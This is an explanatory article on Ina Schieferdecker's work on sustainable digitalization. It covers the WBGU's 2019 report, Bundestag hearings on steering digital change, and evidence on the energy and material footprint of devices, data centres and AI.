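# Ina Schieferdecker on sustainable digitalization and the Bits und Bäume movement

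## Who Ina Schieferdecker is and how she came to the subject

Ina Schieferdecker is a German computer scientist who argued in 2018 and 2019 that digital technology must serve environmental and social sustainability. She made the argument in talks, in essays with the political scientist Dirk Messner, and as one of the nine members of the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU). In the same period, German environmental and digital-rights groups began working together under the name Bits und Bäume ("Bits and Trees"), first at a conference in November 2018.

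In this debate, digitalization means the spread of digital technology through the economy and society, and the changes it brings. Sustainability means meeting people's needs, now and later, within the limits of the Earth's natural systems. Digitalization is sustainable when the technology's own environmental burden stays low and its uses serve environmental and social goals. Bieser, Stürmer and Obwegeser (2026) point out in *Nachhaltige Digitalisierung, digitale Nachhaltigkeit und digitale Verantwortung* that "sustainable digitalization" still has no settled definition. They adopt a common reading of the term, as the field that studies how people can or must shape digitalization so that it best supports sustainability goals.

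### Direct, indirect and rebound effects

Direct effects are the energy and materials used, and the emissions and waste produced, in making, running and discarding digital equipment. Streaming a film, for example, uses electricity in a data centre, in the telecommunications network and in the living room, and the equipment in all three places had to be manufactured. Researchers estimate direct effects with life cycle assessments, which add up a product's effects from production to disposal. Software design influences these effects because it determines how much hardware a program needs and how hard that hardware works.

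Indirect effects are the environmental savings or burdens that arise elsewhere because digital technology changes what people and firms do. A video conference that replaces a business flight saves the flight's fuel. As an example of a burden, Bieser and colleagues point to holiday photographs on social media, which can make other people want to travel and so increase air traffic. They regard indirect effects as far more important than direct ones and much harder to estimate.

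The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency leads to more use. Someone who works from home saves the time and cost of commuting and may spend both on other journeys. If the commute was 100 kilometres a week by car and the extra leisure trips come to 30, the real saving is 70 kilometres and the rebound is 30 per cent. Bieser and colleagues class rebound as one kind of indirect effect. Their discussion of home working also shows why the saving is hard to calculate, since people who rarely go to the office may want a larger flat, or may move further away and accept a longer commute on the days they go in.

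### From software testing to open data and cities

Schieferdecker came to this subject from computer science. She studied mathematical computer science at Humboldt University in Berlin and took her doctorate at TU Berlin in 1993, with a thesis on communication protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. According to her *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker*, she joined what is now Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin institute for applied research on networked systems, in October 1993. She led its testing groups from 1996 to 2013 and was the institute's co-director from January 2015 to September 2019.

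Schieferdecker specialised in testing whether software and networks do what their specifications require. From 1998 to 2014 she worked at the European telecommunications standards body ETSI as an expert on TTCN-3, a standard language for writing such tests. She held a chair at TU Berlin from 2003 to 2011 and again from January 2016 to September 2019. In between she taught at the Freie Universität Berlin. Schieferdecker dates the end of that post to December 2014, but FU Berlin's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ina Schieferdecker* (2018) lists her as head of a research group there until September 2015.

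Around 2010, Schieferdecker began a second line of work, on cities and public data. According to her 2012 speaker biography, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ina Schieferdecker*, for the Berlin digital society conference re:publica, she led the smart-cities initiative at Fraunhofer FOKUS and the project behind Berlin's open data strategy and portal. A smart city uses networked sensors, data and software to run services such as transport and energy. Open data are data that anyone may use, in this case data from public authorities. She wrote the Berlin strategy with Wolfgang Both in 2011, contributed to a study of open government data for the Federal Ministry of the Interior in 2012, and was spokesperson of the Smart City Network Berlin from December 2016 to May 2019.

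This work brought her close to the subject of one half of the later argument, digital commons. These are data, software and knowledge that are open for all to use and that people maintain for the public good. The economic reasoning is that one person's use of a dataset leaves just as much of it for the next person, which is not true of land or water, so restricting access can reduce its value to society. Schieferdecker made the connection explicit in a 2021 handbook chapter on urban data spaces and digital commons.

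The environmental half is much harder to find in her early work. In the bibliography attached to the longer edition of the *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker*, the titles before 2018 are overwhelmingly about testing, security, open data and city platforms. A 2012 piece on smart cities, for a themed newspaper on sustainable ideas for towns, is a rare exception. Titles are a crude guide to contents, but the dates suggest that she came to sustainability as a research subject through the council she joined in 2016.

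Her other new post of those years was at the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society, also called the German Internet Institute, a consortium of five universities and two research institutes in Berlin and Brandenburg. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and later criticized blind faith in computers. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2017–2018* lists her as one of three founding directors, with Martin Emmer and Axel Metzger. Federal funding began on 15 September 2017, with up to 50 million euros for the first five years, and the institute opened six days later. Its guiding question was how individuals and societies can determine their own course in a networked world. Its six research areas included work, digital markets, inequality and democracy, but none had the environment in its name.

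### The advisory council

The federal government set up the WBGU in 1992, ahead of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The cabinet appoints scholars from different disciplines to four-year terms. The research and environment ministries share responsibility for the council, but its members reach their own conclusions. They publish a long flagship report every few years and shorter policy papers in between.

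Schieferdecker dates her council membership from October 2016 to September 2019 and links it to one task, the flagship report on digital change and the transformation towards sustainability. Her author note on the United Nations University's Our World, *Ina Schieferdecker*, also lists her as a council member, alongside her posts at Fraunhofer FOKUS and the Weizenbaum Institute. Her co-author Messner was the council's co-chair at the time.

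The WBGU opened its work on digitalization to the public in 2018 with a discussion paper, *Digitalization: What we need to talk about*. The council labelled it a factsheet, though it consists largely of questions, such as what goals the technical revolution will serve and who will gain or lose power through it. The stated purpose was to start a debate and involve people while the members were still writing, and the council announced a series of events to discuss the questions.

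The German Council for Sustainable Development (RNE, 2018), another official adviser, cited the paper in a recommendation of December 2018 and looked to the WBGU's broader work for input. The RNE described the existing studies of digitalization and sustainability as "first analyses", which suggests the combination was still new in German policy advice. The WBGU's flagship report, *Our Common Digital Future*, followed in April 2019 with the message that governments must actively steer digitalization towards sustainability. Two policy papers came out the same year, one on the United Nations' sustainability agenda and one on a European approach.

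### The ministry and after

In the autumn of 2019 Schieferdecker moved from advising the government to working for it, as head of the department for technological sovereignty and innovation at the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, which funded the Weizenbaum Institute. Smart Prevention's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ina Schieferdecker* (2020), a biography from July 2020, gives the starting date as 1 October 2019, which matches her own account to the month. Her posts at Fraunhofer FOKUS, TU Berlin, the Weizenbaum Institute and the WBGU all ended that September, as did her seats on the jury of the German Environmental Award and on the steering board of a science platform for sustainability. She left the WBGU about a year before a full four-year term would have ended, probably because a senior ministry official could hardly have stayed on a body that advises the government independently.

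She left the ministry in June 2023. She has been an honorary professor at TU Berlin since February 2021 and calls herself an independent researcher on Bluesky (Schieferdecker, 2025). In December 2024 she announced on Bluesky that she was joining the presidium of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society for computer science.

### Her talks and writings on the subject

Her solo talks of 2018 and 2019 survive mainly as slides. These preserve headings, figures and proposals, and can show what she demanded, when and before which audience. Slides seldom include the reasoning a speaker gives aloud, so it may be unclear whether she argued carefully for a point or merely stated it.

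The texts Schieferdecker co-wrote with Messner do set out reasons, but outsiders can't tell which sentences are hers. Her part in the council's reports is even harder to identify. She lists them under "Martina Fromhold-Eisebith et al.", after the member who comes first alphabetically, and includes a report on land use from 2020, the year after she left the council. Being named among the council's authors shows that she shared responsibility for a text, but little about what she contributed to it.

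Apart from the slides and the council's own publications, these are the main items, in order of date:

- 2018: "Die digitalisierte Nachhaltigkeitsgesellschaft" ("The digitalized sustainability society"), a chapter with Messner in *Deutschland und die Welt 2030*, a book on German policy for general readers, which Messner co-edited.
- 2019: an essay with Messner under the same title on Sonnenseite, a website for readers interested in environmental policy.
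- 2019: a chapter with Messner, again under nearly the same title, in a volume on the ecological renewal of the social market economy. The publisher was the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats.
- 2019–2020: a survey with Andrea Hamm and Alexander Willner of edge computing, which means processing data near the place where they arise. It includes a roadmap for developing the technology sustainably, and its audience was researchers in business informatics.
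- 2021: a journal article with Nikolay Tcholtchev on sustainable and reliable technology for resilient cities, and her own chapter on urban data spaces and digital commons. The article addresses researchers on smart cities, the chapter people who manage research data.
- 2024: a keynote at the Weizenbaum Institute on "sustainable intelligence", her term for AI that helps with environmental problems and is itself sparing with resources. A written version, a book chapter with a research agenda, had appeared by May 2025.
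- 2024: a keynote to AI and software researchers at the AISoLA conference, with a paper of her own, Schieferdecker's *Is Your AI-Based System Five Star Sustainable?* (2024), which proposes a simple five-star rating for AI systems.
- April 2025: a panel on software testing, sustainability and resource efficiency at a conference on test automation in Ottawa.

The first three entries are probably versions of a single essay, judging by their titles, so counting them as three separate statements would be a mistake. Her bibliography even lists the foundation's chapter twice, with the authors' names in a different order.

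Fewer publications are recorded for Schieferdecker after she joined the ministry. Her page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Ina Schieferdecker*, has no entries for 2021, 2022 or 2023. Her own list is fuller, but most of what she wrote on policy in those years concerns technological sovereignty, a country's ability to develop or obtain the technologies it needs without one-sided dependence on others. She published on it with Christoph March in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and alone in 2023. Her department was responsible for this subject, so the shift may reflect her job more than a change of mind.

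When Schieferdecker returned to sustainability in 2024, the subject had narrowed from digitalization as a whole to AI, and her audience was mostly fellow researchers. Software testing, her older field, was slower to take up sustainability. After the Ottawa conference, she wrote that she would have liked to hear more there about how the two relate.

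## Her argument that digitalization must serve sustainability

In an essay they wrote in 2018 and revised in 2019, Schieferdecker and Messner argue that politics has to join the digital and sustainability transformations. They reason that societies have to become sustainable by about the middle of the century, and that digital change, which is under way in the same decades, can worsen climate, resource and social problems if left unsteered. Schieferdecker's talks from those years and the WBGU's flagship report make the same argument.

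Members of parliament questioned the council about this argument on 13 November 2019. Messner, his co-chair Sabine Schlacke and the council's secretary-general Maja Göpel appeared before the Bundestag's environment committee, and the *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2019) records the hearing verbatim. Schieferdecker had left for the research ministry six weeks earlier and did not speak. The reasons in the transcript are therefore her co-author's and the council's, and she might have put some of them differently.

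### Why the two changes have to meet

The mid-century deadline comes from the council's belief in absolute natural limits. Göpel named the goal of holding warming to 1.5 degrees and the need to stop biodiversity loss. The incoming European Commission had just announced that it wanted Europe to be climate-neutral by 2050.

Messner said the council's main observation was that the two changes were not being connected. Environmental specialists had long discussed how to transform the economy, while a second transformation, driven by technology, was proceeding without them. Researchers on the two subjects hardly worked together. Schlacke added that digitalization did not appear in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals of 2015, the 17 goals that states want to reach by 2030. This is slightly exaggerated, since one target calls for affordable internet access in the poorest countries, but the goals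 treat digital technology as something to supply, not as a force that could help or hinder all the other goals.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, that digital technology is not inherently green. Messner granted that digital tools make many environmental problems easier to solve. But he said that firms had been digitalizing for twenty years and prosperity was still tied to emissions and resource use.

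Carsten Polenz, a vice president of the software company SAP, illustrated why at an earlier hearing, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 23. Sitzung* (2019). A parcel company's software plans the whole fleet once a day, deciding which parcel goes into which van and which route each van takes. It looks for the plan with the best staffing, costs and revenue. It does not minimize carbon dioxide emissions, although it could. Polenz thought digitalization could help companies become sustainable but would not necessarily do so without a political framework. His admission carries more weight because SAP sells such software.

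Messner's preferred remedy was an old idea, ecological tax reform. Companies use new technology to save whatever is expensive. If the state taxes labour heavily and energy lightly, they will mostly use software to save on staff. If it moves part of the tax from labour to energy and materials, they have more reason to use the same software to save those instead. Messner hoped that such prices would direct digitalization towards lowering emissions and resource use, whereas at present it mainly replaces workers.

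Another remedy was to change what research the state funds. Göpel told the committee that Schieferdecker had shown the council how little sustainability counted in research funding, both when scientists applied for money to develop digital technologies and when funders awarded it. Schieferdecker had run a large applied research institute and knew the procedure firsthand. Göpel was looking forward to seeing what Schieferdecker would do about the problem at the ministry.

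In December 2018 RNE's *nachhaltig_UND_digital* (2018) reached the same general conclusion as the WBGU. It recommended that the government make sustainable development the political framework for digital change. The paper also warned that digital change carried considerable risks to social cohesion and democracy, though it offered enormous opportunities.

### The three dynamics of the digital age

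*Towards our Common Digital Future* (Fromhold-Eisebith, Grote and colleagues, 2019), the English summary of the flagship report, lists Schieferdecker among the lead authors. A photograph in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *WBGU report* (2019) shows her at the event on 11 April 2019 where the council handed the report to the research and environment ministers. The flagship report's central idea is to divide the digital age into three "dynamics", which Messner explained to the committee. All three have already begun, but their effects become strong at different times.

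The first dynamic runs to 2030 and concerns using digital technology for the existing Sustainable Development Goals. An example is the circular economy, in which manufacturers recover and reuse materials. To do this, they have to know where a product is, what it contains and what condition it is in, which they can now learn from sensors and networked databases. As another example, Göpel said that good data did not yet exist for 68 per cent of the environmental indicators attached to the goals.

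The council also rated the likely effect of digitalization on each goal, though these ratings are best read as informed guesses. Schlacke described them as a rough thumbs up or thumbs down and acknowledged that the science behind them was incomplete because nobody had tried this before. The members had argued at length over whether they could publish the ratings.

The second dynamic covers deep changes in society, which the council expected by 2030 or 2040. Labour markets may change abruptly, and a few companies may gain control of most data. Messner's most vivid example was surveillance, because a state can trace people with the same techniques a manufacturer uses to trace a product through its life. He said that 40 per cent of humanity lived under authoritarian or totalitarian rule. He also feared a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Many poor countries had reduced poverty by joining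 the old industrial economy, but most of them lacked the research base to join the new one.

The third dynamic concerns the future of human beings, and Messner expected its full effects only in two or three decades. Digital technology, combined with genetics and synthetic biology, might extend human abilities. He said that everyone wants to treat Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy, but asked whether people also want to manipulate healthy brains so that they think better. He called for ethical limits on such work and an immediate public debate.

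This last part is an odd fit for a report on the environment, as Messner conceded. He justified it by arguing that environmental policy is in the end policy for human development. That view of sustainability is defensible, but it means the argument has to cover both parcel vans and brain implants. One body of evidence can no longer support the whole argument, and evidence for the first dynamic does little to support the third.

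The goal is the "digitalized sustainability society" of the essay's title. Judging by what Messner, Schlacke and Göpel told the committee, it would run entirely on renewable energy and keep materials in use. Prices would reflect the use of natural resources. Citizens could choose between digital platforms, and people would be able to trace and answer for decisions that machines prepare. Messner wanted Europe to develop AI and digital infrastructure around human needs and sustainability from the start. The council gave no date for reaching this goal and no measure of whether a society had reached it.

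### Artificial intelligence

Messner thought the most important trait of the new technologies might be that machines were acquiring analytical abilities, which had until then been humans' competitive advantage. He said AI could already play chess and Go, recognize faces and voices, and translate as well as people or better. His newest example was a book on battery research, published by Springer that year and credited to a computer program called Beta Writer. He joked that the book could have earned someone a doctorate, but this overstated the achievement, since the program had condensed articles written by human researchers. His broader claim that AI was moving into intellectual work faster than politicians expected has proved much more accurate.

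The council's representatives hoped that better data and analysis would reveal how ecosystems work and how particular decisions affect them. Lukas Köhler, a Free Democrat, asked about quantum computers, which might one day run climate models too demanding for ordinary machines. Göpel responded with a question she called heretical, asking whether we want solutions that no human can follow.

Her question leads to another, about who should decide. Köhler had mentioned an AI in Oregon that had supposedly bought and managed a forest, and wondered whether the law could let AI systems act as guardians of nature. Schlacke was sceptical, because a legal person has duties as well as rights, and giving both to a machine would require a fundamental debate in society. Göpel pointed out that people had programmed the system and made its currency valid, so people were still responsible. She thought scientists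 could not settle how much of a decision to hand over or how far humans must be able to trace it, because these were political questions.

Schieferdecker shared responsibility for the report behind these answers, but not for the answers themselves. Her later work approaches the subject from the engineering side. In 2024 she proposed a five-star scheme for rating individual AI systems, which is a much smaller task than deciding what a society should delegate to them, and which a developer can carry out.

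### The institutional proposals and what became of them

The essay, the talks and the council's papers make proposals ranging from school lessons to a world summit. The most general is a European model of digitalization. In its paper on Europe, the WBGU complained that there was no convincing alternative to digitalization driven by markets and technical possibility, as in the United States and partly in Europe, or to digitalization that serves authoritarian state power, as in China. It also found too little connection between the new Commission's digital plans and its Green Deal, the programme for climate neutrality. Schlacke wanted the EU to build the alternative on its treaties, which already protect fundamental rights and the environment.

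Several proposals concern power over data and platforms. Messner said five or six large companies ran the entire global data business, and he wanted competition law to deal with this urgently. Open standards also help limit such power. If the technical rules of a service are public, a rival can build a compatible one and users can leave without losing their contacts or files. Schieferdecker had spent much of her career working on such standards.

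The concept of public digital infrastructure is based on the German idea of *Daseinsvorsorge*, the state's duty to make sure everyone has basic services such as water, roads and power. Schlacke wanted to extend this duty to social media. The state would have to guarantee that people can choose between several networks, but would not have to run one itself. Michael Thews, a Social Democrat, gave as a reason that politicians who want to reach the public have to use Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, whose conduct he considered unethical.

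The proposal on digital commons was the most concrete. EU law already lets people reuse much of the data that public authorities collect. Schlacke suggested extending this to private companies, so that data from cars, for example, could help cities plan cleaner transport. She said Germany could pass such a law at once because the EU rules set only a minimum. Personal data and trade secrets would stay protected. These exceptions make the proposal difficult, because a car's movements reveal a great deal about its driver and a manufacturer can call almost any dataset a trade secret. Schlacke acknowledged that scholars had not yet settled which data count as common goods. The WBGU's *Towards our common digital future* applies the same idea to research, asking scientists to share reliable knowledge about the effects of digital technology worldwide through digital commons.

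Digital education is meant to reduce unequal access to education and technology, which could deepen inequality, and to help citizens understand technologies well enough to take part in decisions about them. The WBGU also wanted a binding "United Nations Privacy Convention" with common minimum standards, because national rules alone cannot fully protect people whose data cross borders.

The council wanted to bring these ideas before the world's governments through a charter and a summit. It drafted the charter, also called "Our Common Digital Future", and presented its ideas in New York in July 2019 at the forum where the UN reviews progress on its goals. In its paper for the forum, the WBGU compared its own report to the Brundtland report of 1987, which had made sustainable development a political aim. Messner told the committee that the council was advising the UN to hold a world conference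 on sustainability in the digital age in 2022, thirty years after the Rio summit, and that talks with UN organisations were under way.

Neither seems to have come about in the form the council wanted. The charter is still a draft on the WBGU's website. The UN did hold an environmental meeting, Stockholm+50, in June 2022, but it marked the fiftieth anniversary of an earlier conference, and digital change was a side theme. A coalition of UN bodies, research organisations and governments presented an action plan for digital sustainability there. Germany's environment agency, which Messner had headed since January 2020, helped lead the coalition, so the idea survived on a smaller scale. In September 2024 UN member states adopted a Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which the environment has only a small place.

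The European Union has gone further on platform power and access to data. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts what the largest platforms may do, and the Data Act of 2023 lets public authorities demand data from companies in exceptional situations such as emergencies. Schlacke had wanted much broader access, for everyday environmental planning. Many people were calling for such laws, so it would be rash to credit the council with either.

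### Whether a state can steer digital change

The argument is that digital change will not become sustainable by itself, so politics must make it sustainable. This assumes that politics can do so. Tilman Santarius, a Berlin professor of sustainable digitalization who appeared beside Polenz in May 2019, was confident that it could. He told the members that Silicon Valley did not simply impose digitalization on the rest of the world, and that governments could shape it by combining regulation, incentives and taxes. He welcomed a new environment ministry paper on the subject but found that it relied more on subsidies than on regulation.

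One of his examples shows how much steering might involve. His group calculated that a self-driving taxi in constant use could handle about 4,000 gigabytes of data a day, and that 1.5 million of them would generate as much data as all 3.5 billion people then online. Such cars should therefore remain a niche product. A government would then have to restrict something that companies want to sell and customers may want to use, which is much harder than subsidizing a railway app.

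At the November hearing Bettina Hoffmann of the Greens said that the council spoke of shaping technology from the beginning, but it was too late for that. Companies were already building 5G mobile networks, and digitalization was mostly strengthening existing trends, including higher consumption of power and resources. Messner replied that this was true of the internet and mobile phones but not of AI, which stood just before the steep part of an exponential curve, so there was still time for preventive policy. He was right about the curve, as OpenAI released ChatGPT almost exactly three years later. But three years is very little time to write a law, let alone to found the international institutions that the council had in mind.

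Schlacke's answer to Hoffmann was more modest. "We cannot halt the processes", she said; politics should join those already under way, especially the ones that private companies drive. This is somewhat less than the flagship report promises, because politics may then influence the direction of digitalization but has accepted the technology and pace that others chose.

Messner also described how badly equipped the state was. When someone at a meeting of ministries asked how many experts each had in AI, machine learning and virtual reality, most had fewer than a handful. He judged that Europe was in the second or third row, behind China and the United States. The council wanted Europe to catch up and be more careful at the same time. Messner thought care could become Europe's trademark. He may be right, but he gave the committee no evidence that customers or investors would reward it.

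The means are even weaker abroad. Judith Skudelny, another Free Democrat, observed that satellites and data can make forest fires visible, but that Brazil's government had shown no interest in transparency about that summer's fires. Göpel agreed with the principle behind her question, that people, rather than technology, decide whether to disclose what they do. This is consistent with the council's whole approach, but it means that a global data system depends on governments it might embarrass.

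Hubertus Zdebel of the Left Party asked for the council's main recommendations to the federal government. Messner named modernization of public institutions, ethical limits, regulation and incentives, and said they all had to happen at once. Schlacke explained that the council's mandate was global and that it had not examined Germany's own digital agenda or AI strategy. As a result, the council's most detailed proposals address the EU and the UN, where Germany is one member among many, and the hearing left unclear what the German government should do first.

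So the case for steering is stronger than the case that steering on this scale will succeed. States can change prices, set product rules and attach conditions to research funding, and each of these would alter what engineers build. But the texts assume, more than they show, that these measures together would give states control over the direction of digital change.

### Growth and ecological limits

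The members of parliament pressed hardest on decoupling, which means economic growth without growth in resource use or emissions. Thews asked when somebody would finally act if twenty years of digitalization had failed to achieve decoupling. Ralph Lenkert of the Left Party thought that digitalization was increasing total resource use. Köhler suspected that Germany had achieved decoupling only by moving production abroad, but none of the council's three representatives addressed this point.

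Messner's statement that there had been no decoupling was too sweeping, because Germany's greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 while its economy grew. He was right about the world as a whole, where both emissions and material use were still rising.

Economic growth makes it harder for a society to cut its use of a material. To halve that use within thirty years, a society whose economy does not grow must reduce the amount it uses per euro of output by about 2.3 per cent a year. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the reduction must be about 4.2 per cent a year. Digital tools can help with such gains in efficiency, but only if people do not use the savings to consume more.

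In practice they often do. Santarius told the May Bundestag hearing that replacing analogue products with digital ones had so far been a zero-sum game. Streaming a film could save resources compared with a DVD, but people now watch so many more films that the saving disappears. An e-book reader has to replace 30 to 60 printed books before it brings any benefit. He also saw a commercial reason, which better software will not remove: most large platforms depend on personalized advertising, whose purpose is to make people buy more.

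Rainer Kraft of the right-wing AfD asked the council how much energy Germany would use in the transformed society, given that digitalization needs more and the government wanted to use less. He had to ask twice. Messner answered that greater efficiency would make the switch to renewable energy cheaper, and that the new demand would be compatible with the climate only if all of the energy was renewable. Göpel said that no institution could predict the total, and that what mattered was where the energy came from and what damage each kilowatt-hour did. Kraft called that irrelevant, and she contradicted him.

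Göpel's answer is sound for the climate, because a society can use more electricity and still stay within its emissions limit if each kilowatt-hour causes almost no emissions. It works less well for materials, because wind turbines, batteries and computers all contain mined metals. Göpel herself acknowledged the dilemma that some of the metals needed for electrification lie beneath forests that must remain standing to preserve biodiversity. Recycling helps, but recycled metal cannot cover the demand as long as the total stock of equipment grows.

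The council's instruments leave the same gap. A tax makes resources more expensive, but a rich or fast-growing economy may simply pay it. Only a fixed cap on total resource use guarantees that a limit holds, and growth must then fit under the cap or stop. Göpel called absolute limits part of the council's DNA, yet the measures that she, Messner and Schlacke offered the committee were mostly about efficiency, prices and cleaner supply. Göpel even proposed a "bit tax" to discourage needlessly high picture quality in streaming, because it would save energy without restricting consumption in general. On climate, the council had a way to reconcile growth with ecological limits, provided the switch to renewable energy succeeds. On materials, it called for both without explaining how to reconcile them.

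## The energy and materials that digital systems use, and her remedies

Schieferdecker argued that digital devices and services must consume less in two talks, one given on 25 June 2019 and another about Industry 4.0, the German name for factories with networked machines. She wanted a right to repair in place of planned obsolescence, the practice of designing or supporting a product so that its owner must replace it sooner than necessary. She also called for incentives and regulation, digital footprints for products, a circular economy, environmental monitoring and sustainability indicators for new technology. Other researchers have worked out many details of such remedies and measured parts of the environmental footprint of digital systems.

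The digital sector causes between 1.5 and 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to Bieser in *Das Digitalisierungsdilemma*. End devices, data centres and networks each account for between a quarter and 45 per cent of that. The sector's electricity use rose by 29 per cent from 2007 to 2020, or about 2 per cent a year, which is surprisingly little given that smartphones and streaming spread around the world in those years.

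When Schieferdecker gave her talks, materials were at least as good a reason for concern as electricity. Lorenz Hilty, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, counts 50 to 60 metals in today's hardware. Hilty (2019) points out in *Dematerialisierung durch Digitalisierung* that mining some of them seriously harms people and the environment.

### Longer lives for devices

The case for repair depends on how much of a device's footprint comes from making it. For a laptop, Gröger (2019), in *Informationstechnik als materielle Basis der Digitalisierung*, gives 250 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for production and 25 kilograms for each year of use. CO2 equivalent is a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The yearly footprint is the production footprint divided by the years of use, plus the footprint of a year's use:

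| Laptop | Production, kg per year | Use, kg per year | Total, kg per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced after four years | 62.5 | 25 | 87.5 |
| Replaced after six years | 41.7 | 25 | 66.7 |
| Twice as efficient, replaced after four years | 62.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

Two more years of use cut the yearly footprint by 24 per cent. Over six years the saving comes to 125 kilograms, so a repair helps the climate if the new battery or screen causes less than that. Replacing a very efficient laptop every four years still does more damage than keeping an ordinary one for six, as the last row shows. Gröger calculates that the efficient model would need 20 years to make up for its own production.

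These figures are from 2019 and describe one typical laptop. Servers run day and night, and electricity makes up much more of their footprint. Replacing an old server early can therefore reduce emissions, although it still uses up metals.

A right to repair would make manufacturers supply spare parts, instructions and tools to owners and independent workshops. It can fail because an hour of a technician's time in Germany may cost more than a cheap new device. Incentives can help, such as the voucher Austria introduced in 2022, which paid half the cost of repairing an electrical appliance, up to 200 euros. Some of that money inevitably goes to people who would have paid for the repair themselves.

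Software is a harder obstacle. Hilty thinks ordinary updates probably turn more equipment into waste than planned obsolescence does, because each new version puts a greater load on the hardware. Working printers, scanners and monitors become useless when a new operating system doesn't support them. He fears the same will happen to cookers, washing machines and toys as manufacturers connect them to the internet.

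A right to repair would therefore have to cover software too, and manufacturers would have to disclose that software. Hilty suggests deriving a "right to material self-determination" from property law, so that owners keep control of what they buy. Disclosure alone would not keep an old device safe, because somebody would still have to write security updates, and there may be nobody willing to do that for a rare model.

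EU law has moved much closer to what Schieferdecker demands. The EU's 2019 ecodesign rules contained repair requirements for only five product groups. Siddharth Prakash of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, wanted such requirements for all electronics, with spare parts available for at least ten years and delivered within five working days instead of 15, the science news service idw reported.

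Since June 2025, manufacturers of smartphones and tablets have had to keep important spare parts available for seven years after they stop selling a model. They must also offer free operating-system updates for five years, but the wording binds them only if they provide updates at all. Under a repair directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, manufacturers of phones, tablets, washing machines and some other goods must repair them for a reasonable price even after the guarantee has run out, and may not use software to obstruct repairs without good reason. The directive did not originally cover laptops, and it does not give owners the disclosure that Hilty wants.

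### Efficiency, rebound and the growth of AI

Schieferdecker's demand that services consume less mostly concerns data centres. Operators can buy more efficient chips, run several programs on one server or cool the building with less electricity. Programmers can write software that needs less computing.

German data centres used 17.9 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, between 3 and 4 per cent of the country's consumption. Radgen (2023) reports in *Energy Management for AI* that almost 12 terawatt-hours went to the computing equipment and most of the rest to cooling. The industry's usual measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the total electricity used divided by the electricity used for computing, which is about 1.5 in this case. A data centre that used electricity only for computing would have a PUE of 1.

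If every German data centre had reached 1.2 with the same computing equipment, the total would have fallen by a fifth, to 14.4 terawatt-hours. But the saving would be cancelled if the equipment's demand grew by 24 per cent. That demand more than doubled between 2010 and 2022, a pace at which it grows by 24 per cent in less than four years.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway. The rebound effect is the part that efficiency itself causes. Suppose a video service uses 100 megawatt-hours a year and its engineers halve the electricity needed for each hour of viewing. They expect to save 50 megawatt-hours. If the service becomes cheaper or smoother as a result and people watch 40 per cent more, it uses 70 megawatt-hours. The actual saving is 30, so the rebound cancels 40 per cent of the expected saving. If viewing doubles, the saving disappears, and if it more than doubles, the service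 uses more electricity than before.

Hilty (2018) notes in *Internal Error Systemdenken fehlt* that the energy efficiency of computing hardware has doubled about every 19 months, which makes hardware roughly 80 times as efficient after ten years. Hilty argues that if efficiency alone reduced total consumption, it would have done so already.

AI has made the problem more urgent since 2019. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and that their consumption had been growing by about 12 per cent a year. The agency expected consumption to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the total, with AI as the most important cause of the growth.

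Bieser's slides use 2023 estimates that an AI search takes many times as much electricity as an ordinary one. Google gave a more reassuring figure in August 2025, reporting that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used only 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. But its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The electricity used by a short text prompt is also a poor guide to how much an AI agent uses when it runs for hours.

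On this evidence, Schieferdecker was right to ask for lower consumption, but efficiency alone will not achieve it. Bieser's slides quote advice that developers should also question whether they need AI for a task. Few companies have a commercial reason to do so while customers are paying for AI.

Legislation has addressed efficiency but not total consumption. An EU directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of the same year caps power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.2 for larger data centres that open from July 2026, and at 1.5 for existing ones from July 2027, falling to 1.3 in 2030. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the Act back to what EU law requires.

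The German Energy Agency (dena) considered even the original version of the Act only a first step. dena's *Neue Energiebedarfe digitaler Technologien* points to exemptions in the Act and to the expected growth of edge computing, which Schieferdecker had surveyed with two colleagues. Edge computing can spread the load over many small sites that a law for large data centres does not cover.

### Product data, recycling and indicators

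The digital footprint that Schieferdecker proposes is a record of a product's emissions and materials. The manufacturer collects figures from its suppliers and attaches them to the product, for instance through a code that a phone can scan. Customers could then compare the production emissions of two laptops, and a recycler could see which metals are inside.

The EU is introducing something very similar, called the digital product passport. It will apply first to electric car batteries, from February 2027, and a 2024 ecodesign regulation allows the European Commission to extend it to many other goods. The passport's weak point is its data, because a laptop maker may have hundreds of suppliers, some of whom will estimate their emissions or refuse to disclose them. Manufacturers who calculate emissions differently will also publish figures that nobody can compare.

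Such records would also help a circular economy, but physics and cost limit recycling. Hilty reports that even under optimal industrial conditions, recyclers recover at most 17 of the metals in electronic scrap, and that the rest end up too finely dispersed to recover in practice. When Hilty was writing, most EU countries recycled less than half of their electronic scrap. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024) found that the world formally collected and recycled only 22 per cent of its 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022. Most of the metals in a device stay in use only as long as the device does, so repair is the more important of the two remedies.

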